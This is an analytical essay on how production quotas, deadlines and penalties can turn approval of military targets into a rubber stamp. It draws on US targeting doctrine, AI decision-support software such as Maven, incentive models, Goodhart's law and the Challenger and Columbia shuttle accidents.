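# Quotas and tempo pressure as causes of nominal approval in military targeting

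## How targets are approved and when approval becomes nominal

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching each one with a weapon or some other response. A targeting cell is the staff who develop targets, check them and submit them for a commander's decision. Someone has to approve a target before a strike. Sometimes this approval is nominal, meaning that the person who signed did not check whether the target was valid, or could not have done so.

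Nominal approval has three main explanations. The institutional explanation is that it often results from production quotas (numbers of targets or strikes that a unit must deliver in a period), leaders' demands for speed, and penalties for anyone who delays a target. The second explanation is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The third, the policy explanation, is that leaders knowingly set a weak check and accepted its errors.

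### From nomination to strike

The American procedure is the easiest to follow because the United States has made much of it public. The main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the armed forces' manual on joint targeting. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) suggests that instructors still taught the same sequence in August 2026. Other armed forces arrange the work differently, and a manual shows only what staff are supposed to do.

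Suppose an intelligence analyst believes that a building in a town holds an insurgent group's weapons, though it might be a general store. The example comes from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, an article about the US standards for target files. The analyst nominates the building for development and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages for the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. She has to establish what the building is, what it does for the enemy and how sure she can be. Targeteers, the specialists who turn intelligence into targets, then work out whether striking it would serve the commander's objectives. They also fill the gaps in the folder, and the building becomes a candidate target once the folder meets a set standard.

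Imagery specialists have a narrower job. A certified analyst measures the position of the aimpoint, the exact spot a weapon should hit, in three dimensions. The measurement can be accurate even if the building is a shop rather than a military target.

If the commander thinks a target has a high risk of misidentification, or may have both civilian and military uses, he can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, since that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. They are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

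In the next step, validation, a board or similar body checks the candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force). If it passes, the building goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, which helps only if they have entered the right buildings and kept the entries current.

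The building now competes with other targets for aircraft and missiles. Planners select the weapon, and trained staff estimate the collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and civilian property. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision moves up to the defense secretary or the president. A lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Both the estimate and the legal advice depend on the earlier identification. An estimator who believes the building is a weapons store may count the people next door and miss the customers inside. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, argues that a legal review that starts from an outdated classification will not expose it.

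The commander then approves the plan, rejects it or approves it with changes. He normally works from a draft list of prioritized targets and a briefing on the reasons for them, so a single decision can cover many folders. The units then receive their orders, and their planners should confirm that the target is at the location given in the folder and is still worth striking. After the strike, staff assess the result.

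### Planned targets and targets that appear

Much of this work can happen long before a war. US regional commands keep databases of targets, often with folders attached, for the conflicts they plan for. A stock of targets prepared before anyone needs them is a target bank. It gives staff months or years in which to check, but it also ages. A correct entry can become a wrong one while nobody touches it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the joint force that uses a target remains responsible for the quality of the intelligence even when another organization produced it. (A later edition has since replaced that one.)

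Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about and plan for in advance. Some have a fixed strike time. Others are on call, meaning that staff prepare the strike and wait for the right moment or for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting covers opportunities that arise during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. These may be known targets that nobody had selected for that day or unexpected ones, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. Crews and staff find the object, fix its position and identity, track it, choose a means of attack, engage it and assess the result.

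The same general standards of diligence apply to planned targets and targets of opportunity, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a target of opportunity may have a less detailed file by the time of attack. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, several steps can merge and the approval process can become very short.

Some of this haste is unavoidable because the enemy controls the timing, as when a launcher is about to drive away. But the deadline for striking a building that has stood in the same place for ten years usually comes from the attacker's own side, and the institutional explanation mostly concerns deadlines of this kind.

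### Where software enters

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets, leaving the formal decision to people. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on its history, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that every US combatant command now uses it.

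In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson described the display as something like Google Earth for war, a map whose white dots each give an elevation, coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. A user can pass a possible target from the map into a workflow for commanders to consider. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this. Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems. The software is thus involved early, when somebody first notices and identifies an object, and it then carries that identification along the chain.

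Less copying between systems could leave more time to look at evidence, but the number of candidate targets also rises, so it is not clear whether checking gets better or worse. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the addition of large language models and 5,000 after. Giving each of 5,000 targets ten minutes of human attention would take around 830 hours of work a day, or about 70 people on twelve-hour shifts. The 5,000 figure is the system's processing capacity, and many of those targets may never reach a commander. Still, the time available for each one depends on how many people the institution assigns to review.

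Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a bolder claim in remarks that Democracy Now! rebroadcast. He said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, that is about five minutes per target, assuming twelve-hour days. Sankar was speaking loosely and promoting his own product, so the figure is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a target, but it does show that he considers this speed a selling point.

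Manson also told GZERO Media about an army artillery targeter who began as a skeptic, came around, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. This may be automation bias, but he could also see little of why the machine had flagged the targets, so even a more suspicious person would have had little to check its suggestions against. One secondhand anecdote is not enough to separate the two causes.

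### What the law and US policy require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats this duty as binding customary law. What counts as feasible depends on the operational environment, the time available and the resources at hand. According to the same analysis, the data must at least be reasonably current. Article 52(3) adds that, in case of doubt, a place normally used for civilian purposes must be presumed civilian.

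The phrase "time available" is hard to apply to quotas, since time can be short because the enemy is moving or because a headquarters has promised a certain number of strikes by a set date. Because the duty falls on planners as well as on the person who decides, there is a good argument that planners cannot excuse a poor check by citing a time shortage they created. That reading is open to dispute, and the word "feasible" does not settle it.

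The wording of US policy is looser still. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 white paper in which the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no one level suits every case. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that proposes a target and leaves the rest to people would seem to fall outside it, although the weapon that later hits the target may fall inside.

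That gap may narrow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defense bill whose sections on military AI, as well as those on autonomous weapons, would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states called for in September 2025. None of these phrases on its own specifies what an officer must look at or for how long. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance to senators that "humans make decisions", which Lyngaas quotes, doesn't specify this either, and humans could make every decision without checking any of the targets.

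### Telling a real check from a nominal one

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

At a minimum, the reviewer needs evidence good enough to reveal a wrong target, including the source and date of that evidence, and enough time to examine it. The reviewer must also be able to hold, question or return a target without harming their reputation or career. If any of these conditions is missing, the approval is nominal, however conscientious the reviewer is. Approval is also nominal when all of them are met but the reviewer does not examine the evidence. Automation bias would be easiest to recognize in that case, since ignorance, haste and fear could not explain the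 lapse.

On paper, American commanders can refuse targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against "simply servicing a list of targets", but they also caution that removing one seemingly isolated target can make an entire list ineffective. A commander who removes a target may therefore have to justify the damage to the plan. That is a reasonable military concern and need not amount to a penalty. A manual cannot show whether a junior analyst could send a target folder back as freely.

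A quick decision does not prove that approval was nominal. Before an on-call strike against a missile launcher, for example, staff may have studied the site for weeks, the lawyer may have reviewed the plan, and the commander may know the file. If a live video feed then shows the launcher in the expected place and the road empty, the commander can approve the strike in half a minute and still have made a real check, because the only open question was whether the scene still matched the plan, and the commander could see that it did. Judging even the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza therefore requires knowing what work came before them and whether the reviewer knew of it.

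The folder for the suspected weapons store described earlier spends six weeks passing through quality control, validation, weapon selection and legal review, and every office does its own part properly. But the identification rests on a four-year-old photograph, and nobody asks for a newer one or checks whether the building is now a shop. The approval is nominal on that question, even if it is sound on the choice of weapon. It therefore makes more sense to ask which facts somebody checked than to call a whole procedure genuine or nominal.

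The hardest case is a commander who relies on a colleague's check. No senior officer can open every folder on a long list, and a definition that required it would make nearly all high-level approvals nominal. It seems better to count an approval as real when a colleague did the checking, even if the commander never saw the photograph, as long as the colleague had the information, time and freedom to object. The commander must also know what the colleague checked and how recently, and doubts must be able to reach him.

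Without those terms, each person may rely on someone else to check the target. The commander assumes that the targeteer verified the building, the targeteer assumes that the database is current, and the database staff assume that anyone planning a strike will look again. Just Security assigns a share of the duty to verify to targeting officers, lawyers and the commander alike. That is sensible, but people can easily leave a shared duty to someone else. A commander can ask an analyst what she saw and when, but he can learn the same about a dot on a software map only if the system stores and displays its source and date.

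Nominal approval is difficult to detect from a signature or a time stamp. An investigator would need to know what evidence the people below the commander had, how many other targets they had to clear that day, and what happened to the last person who sent a target back.

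## How quotas, deadlines and penalties can produce approval without review

Reviewers can stop really checking targets either because they have too many to clear in a day or because the last person who sent one back was punished. This can happen even if they are competent and have no special faith in software. The worked examples below show how, using simple arithmetic. Their figures are invented and are not estimates for any real targeting cell.

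### Minutes per target

The time available for each target is the number of reviewers, times the hours they each work, divided by the number of targets. Ten reviewers working ten hours have 100 hours between them. If they receive 50 targets, each target gets two hours. If they receive 1,000, each gets six minutes, and restoring the two hours would take 200 reviewers. A shorter deadline also reduces the time per target. If headquarters wants the 50 targets after five hours instead of ten, each gets one hour.

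Six minutes may be enough to confirm a fact that a colleague established that morning, but it is too short to find out how old a photograph is, ask for a newer one and wait for the answer. If a proper check takes 40 minutes, the cell can check 150 of the 1,000 targets properly and sign the other 850 unread, or glance at all of them and properly check none. Checking the 150 riskiest is clearly better, but the other 850 will carry the same signature.

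The problem is familiar outside the military. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision is the strongest and slowest form of human control, and it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the capacity to review code does not grow just because machines write more of it. Both works deal with civilian software and neither measures what happens in a targeting cell, but there too machines can produce more for people to review without increasing their capacity to review it.

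Reviewers who are short of time tend to check things that are quicker to judge, such as whether the folder is complete or whether the previous office signed it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) formally models this shift in scientific publishing. As the pressure on verification grows, judgment shifts from the truth of a claim to proxies for it, and at some point individual researchers no longer benefit from the effort to be right. A complete folder is such a proxy, because it can contain every page and still identify a shop as a military target.

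### Further down the list

A quota can also increase the number of wrong targets that reach reviewers. Suppose a cell has 400 candidates, ranked from best to worst, and 90 percent of the first 150 are correct but only 60 percent of the other 250 are. Filling a quota of 150 means including 15 wrong targets. Filling a quota of 400 means including 115, because 100 of the additional 250 are wrong. The number of wrong targets grows almost eightfold when the quota grows less than threefold.

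This happens even if the reviewers are as good as before. If they catch four out of five wrong targets, 3 get through under the small quota and 23 under the large one. Rejecting the other 92 under the large quota leaves the cell 92 short of its 400, with no candidates in reserve. Headquarters sees the shortfall but may not be able to tell whether the cell rejected bad targets or worked slowly.

The example assumes that the supply of good targets is fixed. Better sensors or software might find another 250 good ones, and then the larger quota would not cause this harm. The supply can also shrink, because after weeks of bombing a force may have hit most of the targets it was sure about. The cell then has to go further down the list to meet the same quota. The example also assumes that the cell can tell strong candidates from weak ones. If it can't, a longer list contains more errors than a short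 one, but in the same proportion.

Economists would recognize this as a case of Goodhart's law, named after the former Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the catchier version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand act that began modern inflation targeting, so he evidently did not oppose numerical goals in general.

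When a targeting cell checks every candidate before approving it, a rising count of approvals probably means that the staff have found more targets. Once headquarters demands a certain count, the cell can reach it by accepting weaker candidates or by checking less, and the count becomes a less reliable measure of what the staff know about the enemy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant stress covers several distinct failures. The distinction matters here because a cell can accept weaker candidates without changing how anyone reviews them, so a stricter reviewer would help only if headquarters tolerated the shortfall.

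In a 1976 paper reprinted as Campbell (2011), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law about social statistics: the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. In another, the US military introduced the "body count" in Vietnam as a cautious replacement for inflated estimates of enemy dead. It then used the count to evaluate battalions, and senior officers passed the pressure to score well down to field commanders.

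Campbell goes further and attributes Lieutenant William Calley's part in the My Lai massacre to the pursuit of bodies for a weekly report. That attributes too much to one indicator, and Campbell calls his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". The body count also measured results after the fact, whereas a target quota applies before an attack. The example still shows how a number that began as a safeguard against exaggeration became a goal.

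### The price of holding a target

Now suppose that a reviewer has enough time but thinks only of her own interests. Let *p* be the chance that the target is wrong, *a* the chance that someone traces the error to her if it is, *L* what that would cost her, and *c* the penalty for delay. She will hold the target only if

*p* × *a* × *L* > *c*.

For example, a target might have a 10 percent chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.1), and an error might have a 1 percent chance of being traced to the approver (*a* = 0.01). Her penalty is 1,000 if an error is traced to her and 5 if she holds the target, in arbitrary units such as points on a career scale. Approval has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1, which is less than 5, so she approves. If the chance of tracing an error is 10 percent instead, the expected penalty for approval is 10 and she holds the target, even though her opinion of it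 is the same.

The inequality also gives the level of doubt at which she would start to hold targets. If her chance of being traced is 1 percent, she approves any target with less than a 50 percent chance of being wrong. If her chance of being traced is 10 percent, that limit falls to 5 percent. If it is below half a percent, she approves even a target she knows to be wrong, because the expected penalty for approving it is less than the certain penalty for holding it.

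This also explains why she might not look at the evidence at all. At a 1 percent chance of being traced, a check that always showed whether the target was wrong would save her only half a point on average, because one time in ten it would find an error, and she would then lose 5 points by holding the target instead of an expected 10 by approving it. If the check takes more than half a point's worth of effort, she skips it. At a 10 percent chance of being traced, the same check is worth 4.5 points. Below half a percent, it is worth nothing, since she would approve the target whatever it showed. Checking may even leave her worse off if superiors punish a reviewer who saw a problem more severely than one who never looked.

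Quotas, deadlines and penalties can produce approval without review even when reviewers don't place too much trust in machines. A reviewer may judge the risk of error accurately, and the proposed target may come from software or a colleague. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly describes a programmer who skims machine-written code as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. It cites experiments in which people engaged more when checking was easier or the consequences of an error were more apparent.

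### Rewarding only the work that can be counted

Economists have a more general explanation of why rewarding volume drives out checking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. In one example, a contractor is renovating a house, and the owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he pays attention to detail. The contractor divides his attention between the two, and an hour spent on either takes the same effort. The paper also assumes that a job done with no care is worth nothing to the owner.

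If the owner pays a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor earns extra only for the hours he spends on speed, not care. He therefore moves all his hours to speed, and the job becomes worthless. If the owner pays a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favor either task and is willing to divide his time as she asks. The best contract in the model therefore has no bonus, even though the owner could measure punctuality and even if the contractor does not mind risk.

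A targeting cell is measured on delivering targets but not on checking them. Officers do not earn a commission per target, so the reward for delivering them has to come through promotion or reputation, which can be enough to create pressure for output. According to Guernica's *anything that moves*, many senior officers in Vietnam set "production quotas" for their units, and junior officers, who generally had six months in the field to earn a promotion, were under constant pressure to produce kills.

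The result that any bonus eliminates care also depends on the assumption that the two tasks only compete for hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task makes more sense when doing it also makes the other one easier. For example, an analyst who builds a folder on a supposed weapons store may discover that it is a shop. The model therefore supports the weaker claim that bonuses tend to reduce care, and this tendency should be strongest where producing a target teaches the staff little about whether it is valid. Software that fills in most of a folder might reduce what the staff learn, though this is a conjecture.

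The proposed remedy is to split the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another person the rest, with strong rewards only for the first. In a targeting cell, the people who find targets could have a numerical goal while the people who check them have none. This would fail if headquarters judged the commander of both groups by the total number of targets, since the commander could easily pass the pressure on to the checkers.

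### Duty, conscience and pride

Real reviewers are less selfish than the one in the example. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy working up to some limit, and that teachers will teach some skills that no test measures. A reviewer may also refuse to approve a doubtful target because people could die.

Conscience can be added to the formula as *d*, a measure of how much a wrong approval would trouble the reviewer whether or not anyone finds out. She now holds the target if *p* × (*a* × *L* + *d*) is greater than *c*. With the original 1 percent chance of being traced and a *d* of 50, the left side is 0.1 × (10 + 50) = 6. She therefore holds a target she would have approved out of self-interest alone, even though *d* is only one-twentieth of the penalty *L*. This seriously weakens any inference of nominal approval from incentives alone.

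A sense of duty can also lead a reviewer to approve a strike quickly. If the target is a gun shelling soldiers on her own side, delaying approval may get some of them killed. Pride can similarly encourage either care or speed, since an officer can be proud of careful work or of a unit that always meets its quota.

Even a conscientious reviewer has limited time. If this same reviewer has 1,000 targets, six minutes for each and a 10 percent chance of error on every one, then under the formula she should hold them all. No headquarters at war would tolerate that for long. It might replace her, or she might begin to rely on someone else to worry about errors.

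The formula is also weak because nobody can measure these quantities in a real cell, so an analyst could make it fit almost any decision by choosing *d* after the event. The direction of change can still be tested. If a commander reduces the penalty for delay, or starts tracing errors to the people who approved them, reviewers should hold more targets. If they don't, something other than incentives is probably driving the approvals.

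### Several signatures

Adding reviewers can let more wrong targets through if each reviewer checks less carefully because others will also look. An office that catches 80 percent of wrong targets lets through 200 of every 1,000. Three such offices working independently let through only 8. But if each of the three catches just 30 percent because it relies on the other two, 343 get through.

Dividing the blame can have the same result. The reviewer who faced a 10 percent chance of being traced held her target. If that chance is spread over five people who sign the same folder, each faces 2 percent. The expected penalty for approving is then 2 for each of them, which is less than the penalty of 5 for delay, so all five approve. With some extra assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a related conclusion about job design, that each task should be the responsibility of just one person.

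The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warned that adding guards could increase the very risks they were meant to reduce. One reason is shirking, in which people leave the work to others. Another is common-mode error, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for both effects, but not for a third that Sagan had proposed. A simulation can show only that the argument is coherent. Shirking has some laboratory support. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared a monitoring task found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone, unless they expected feedback on their individual performance.

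Common-mode error is arguably the greater danger in targeting. In the case of the suspected weapons store, every office relied on the same four-year-old photograph. An additional signature is most useful when it is based on different evidence, for example if one office must obtain a recent photograph and another must ask someone who knows the town.

### Telling pressure, automation bias and policy apart

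Any of the three explanations could account for the same signature, so an investigator has to look at the circumstances in which it was given. The table shows what the investigator would expect to find if each explanation were the only cause.

| Question | Pressure | Automation bias | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did reviewers know of the errors? | They often suspected, or had no time to find out | No, they believed the output | Leaders knew, and reviewers may have known |
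| Do approvals shift when the quota changes but staff and software do not? | Yes | Little or not at all | Mainly if leaders change the standard too |
| Did an order remove checks? | No, the rule stayed and people stopped following it | No | Yes, or leaders knowingly set a weak check from the start |
| Do reviewers approve targets proposed by people just as readily? | Yes | No | Yes, if the same standard applies |

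Evidence that reviewers knew of the errors is strong evidence against automation bias, but it doesn't show whether pressure or policy led them to approve the targets anyway. If reviewers say they saw nothing wrong, the cause is harder to identify, because they may have trusted the screen or had no time to check further. Messages from the time are better evidence than later testimony, because after a disaster reviewers have a motive to blame their superiors, who in turn have a motive to blame the software.

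Comparing approvals before and after a quota changes offers the best chance of isolating the quota's effect. Suppose a cell approves 70 percent of its candidates in a month with a quota of 100 and 95 percent in a month with a quota of 400, with the same people and software. Automation bias alone would not explain the jump. But quotas usually rise when fighting intensifies, so the candidates may also have changed, or commanders may have had good reason to accept more risk. An investigator would want to have independent reviewers assess a sample of folders from both months and compare the error rates.

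Orders are the most direct evidence of policy. An instruction to stop seeking a second source, or to accept a known error rate, would largely establish that weak review was policy. The lack of a written order is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because leaders can convey the same message by never asking about errors. Rules can also erode without anyone deciding to drop them. In the normalization of deviance, people come to accept departures from a standard because no disaster has followed.

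People who ease off after a machine's check may do the same after a colleague's. *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* reports on researchers who had found such slacking between human partners and then found it with robots. If a targeting cell approves an analyst's suggestions as quickly as the software's, special trust in machines does not explain the quick approvals.

In practice the causes are likely to be mixed. The reviewer in the earlier example, who had a 10 percent chance of being traced, held a target that had a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If a confident label on her screen persuades her that the chance of error is only 4 percent, the expected penalty for approving falls to 4, below the penalty of 5 for holding, and she approves. She would have held the target if she had been more skeptical of the label, or if the penalty for holding had been 3. The approval required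 both automation bias and pressure, so neither can sensibly be singled out as the cause.

A high volume of requests can also make reviewers inattentive, which later looks like a flaw in the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve a program's requests stop paying close attention to them. Whoever sets the number of requests has some control over this psychological lapse.

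Policy can contribute to nominal approval at any point, because leaders set the quotas, the staffing and the penalties. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who knows that the unmeasured work is vital does not reward volume. A headquarters that rewards volume anyway has either misjudged the effect or does not value the check very much. The reason can change during a war. Leaders may set a quota without foreseeing the errors, and later receive a report that one target in ten is wrong. If they then leave the quota, the staffing and the penalties unchanged, policy becomes part of the explanation for the strikes that follow, even though nothing has changed for the reviewers.

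## What accident studies show about rules that erode under pressure

A reviewer can also stop checking because small departures from a rule have come to seem normal to her, even if she never weighs a penalty for delay against the risk of blame. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance and developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she described the loss as "the most well-recorded disaster ever".

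### The seals on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing the seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on a later shuttle accident, recounts what a presidential commission found about Challenger. The joint had behaved unexpectedly on earlier flights, but neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, tested it well enough to learn why. Managers at both came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, although it violated a design requirement.

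The engineers responded to the seal damage by adding a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Because the shuttle kept coming back, their fixes seemed to work. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that the design did not allow for any erosion of the seals, so erosion meant that something was wrong, however many flights had landed safely. He also explained that when engineers cannot work fast enough to meet both strict criteria and the launch schedule, the criteria change "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", and managers can still certify flights on time.

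The night before the Challenger launch was unusually cold, and cold makes an O-ring stiff and slow to seal. Thiokol's engineers objected to the launch in a teleconference with NASA but did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Thiokol's management overruled them and recommended launching. The commission concluded that NASA had required the contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch", when it should have required proof that the launch was safe.

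When data are scarce, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. A target reviewer who is uneasy about a four-year-old photograph is in a similar position if she can put the target on hold only by showing that the building is a shop. The legal presumption that a doubtful place is civilian puts the burden on the people who want to strike it. A targeting cell can reverse that burden without changing its written procedures, by treating a lack of evidence against a target as enough to approve it.

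*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan 2015, first published in 1996) traces the growing acceptance of O-ring damage from 1981 to 1985. Before 1996, *Astronomy* reports, the leading explanation was groupthink, in which members of a group put harmony ahead of facing a problem. Groupthink may describe the final teleconference quite well, but it is less convincing as an explanation for several years of approvals by different people in different meetings.

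Vaughan also rejected the popular account in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, calls that account a story of "amoral calculation". PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), also a summary, lists two causes she found besides the schedule. Parts of the organization tended not to share what they knew with each other, and people minimized unwelcome test results or explained them away. Vaughan called the loss of information between parts of an organization structural secrecy. The commission had likewise found that news of safety problems did not reach key managers, who would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

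Production pressure is still part of Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger launch, but it had begun to affect decisions long before the final meeting. In a passage that SuperSummary quotes, she writes that trading safety against cost and schedule had become "normal and non-deviant" for engineers as well as managers. In another passage, in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, she argues that agreement within the working group could not by itself explain what happened, because the culture of production and structural secrecy kept the group's outlook in place.

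This objection also applies to the claim about quotas. If a cell had a quota and approved a bad target, the reviewer may have sincerely believed that the check was good enough, rather than knowing better and signing to protect her career. She could then truthfully tell an investigator that nobody had pressured her.

A reviewer who sincerely regards the shortcut as normal would also complicate the comparison of approvals before and after a quota changes. In the incentive model, reviewers start checking again once the penalty for delay disappears, but this reviewer might carry on as before until someone showed her an error. So even if approvals stay high after a quota falls, the quota may have caused the habit.

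### The foam on Columbia

NASA repeated the pattern with a different part. When Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry two weeks later, killing its crew of seven. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but debris had caused damage since the first flight in 1981, after which NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles.

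The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA classified losses of foam from the space shuttle's external fuel tank over twenty years. Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over one of the fittings that join the shuttle to the tank.

| Launch | What happened | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known loss of foam from the ramp | An anomaly to resolve before the next flight. NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case, with no mention of fixing the foam. |
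| June 1992 | Largest area of tile damage in shuttle history | One office called it an "accepted flight risk" and another said it was not a safety issue. |
| April 1993 | Foam damaged a large area of tiles | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
| October 2002 | Foam from the ramp dented part of a booster | No anomaly. NASA assigned a study of the cause and flew two more missions before it was due. |
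| January 2003 | Foam hit Columbia's wing | A maintenance matter, until the shuttle was lost |

NASA used "accepted risk" for a known threat that it could not eliminate and considered unlikely to recur, but foam loss recurred constantly. In October 2002, NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not shed foam, but its calculation left out three earlier losses. The Board counted 7 losses in the 72 flights with usable images, or about 10 percent. NASA had not noticed two of the seven until the Board told it to search its old pictures.

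NASA had taken an earlier debris strike more seriously. After debris hit the shuttle Atlantis in 1988, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on a robotic arm. Atlantis had lost a tile and may have survived only because there was a thick aluminum plate underneath. In 2003, managers declined to have Columbia's crew inspect the shuttle or to request images of it in orbit. Columbia wasn't carrying the robotic arm, but managers had little reason to look for another way to inspect it because they believed foam could not seriously damage the shuttle.

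The Board investigated schedule pressure separately. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, and feared losing support from Congress and the White House if it was late. By the late summer of 2002, it needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the Node 2 launch date, and more than half the slides in the monthly briefings to NASA's chief were typically about how many spare days remained in the schedule. Some senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but their workforce disagreed, and the Board concluded that the evidence supported the workforce.

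By all accounts, the date was realistic when NASA approved it in 2001. Delays then used up the spare time, but the date stayed the same. Similarly, a fixed target quota can become unreasonable as the best targets run out.

The evidence that NASA was under schedule pressure is stronger than the evidence that this pressure changed how it classified the foam. The Board wrote only that the Node 2 schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision to keep flying in October 2002. NASA had been calling foam a maintenance issue or an accepted risk since the early 1990s, a decade before the Node 2 date existed, so that deadline cannot have started the practice. It probably did make the classification harder to reverse. Earlier schedules may have contributed, since the Board noted that pressure to fly sometimes seemed to cut short the engineering work on foam.

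To prevent another accident like Challenger, NASA reorganized the shuttle program and created a new safety office at headquarters, but did not give it the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003, schedule pressure, silence from safety staff and a lack of concern about unexpected results had all returned.

### Drift with and without a deadline

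Practice can also drift from the rules without a quota. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the order listing the day's flights had no detailed information about the helicopters, and the air controller did not tell the fighter pilots about them.

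Investigators spent almost two years on the accident without finding a culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook attributes it partly to practical drift, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Drift can be harmless while each unit works alone, but it becomes dangerous when units have to work together and one relies on another to follow a procedure that the other has abandoned. The offices that handle a target folder depend on each other in much the same way.

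Snook's definition does not mention deadlines, and staff may drop a step merely because it is awkward or seems pointless. A targeting cell may therefore ignore its own checklist for reasons other than a quota. Knowing whether the staff stopped using the checklist before or after the quota began would help identify the cause.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave pressure a larger role in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push staff away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work toward the safety limit. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they last.

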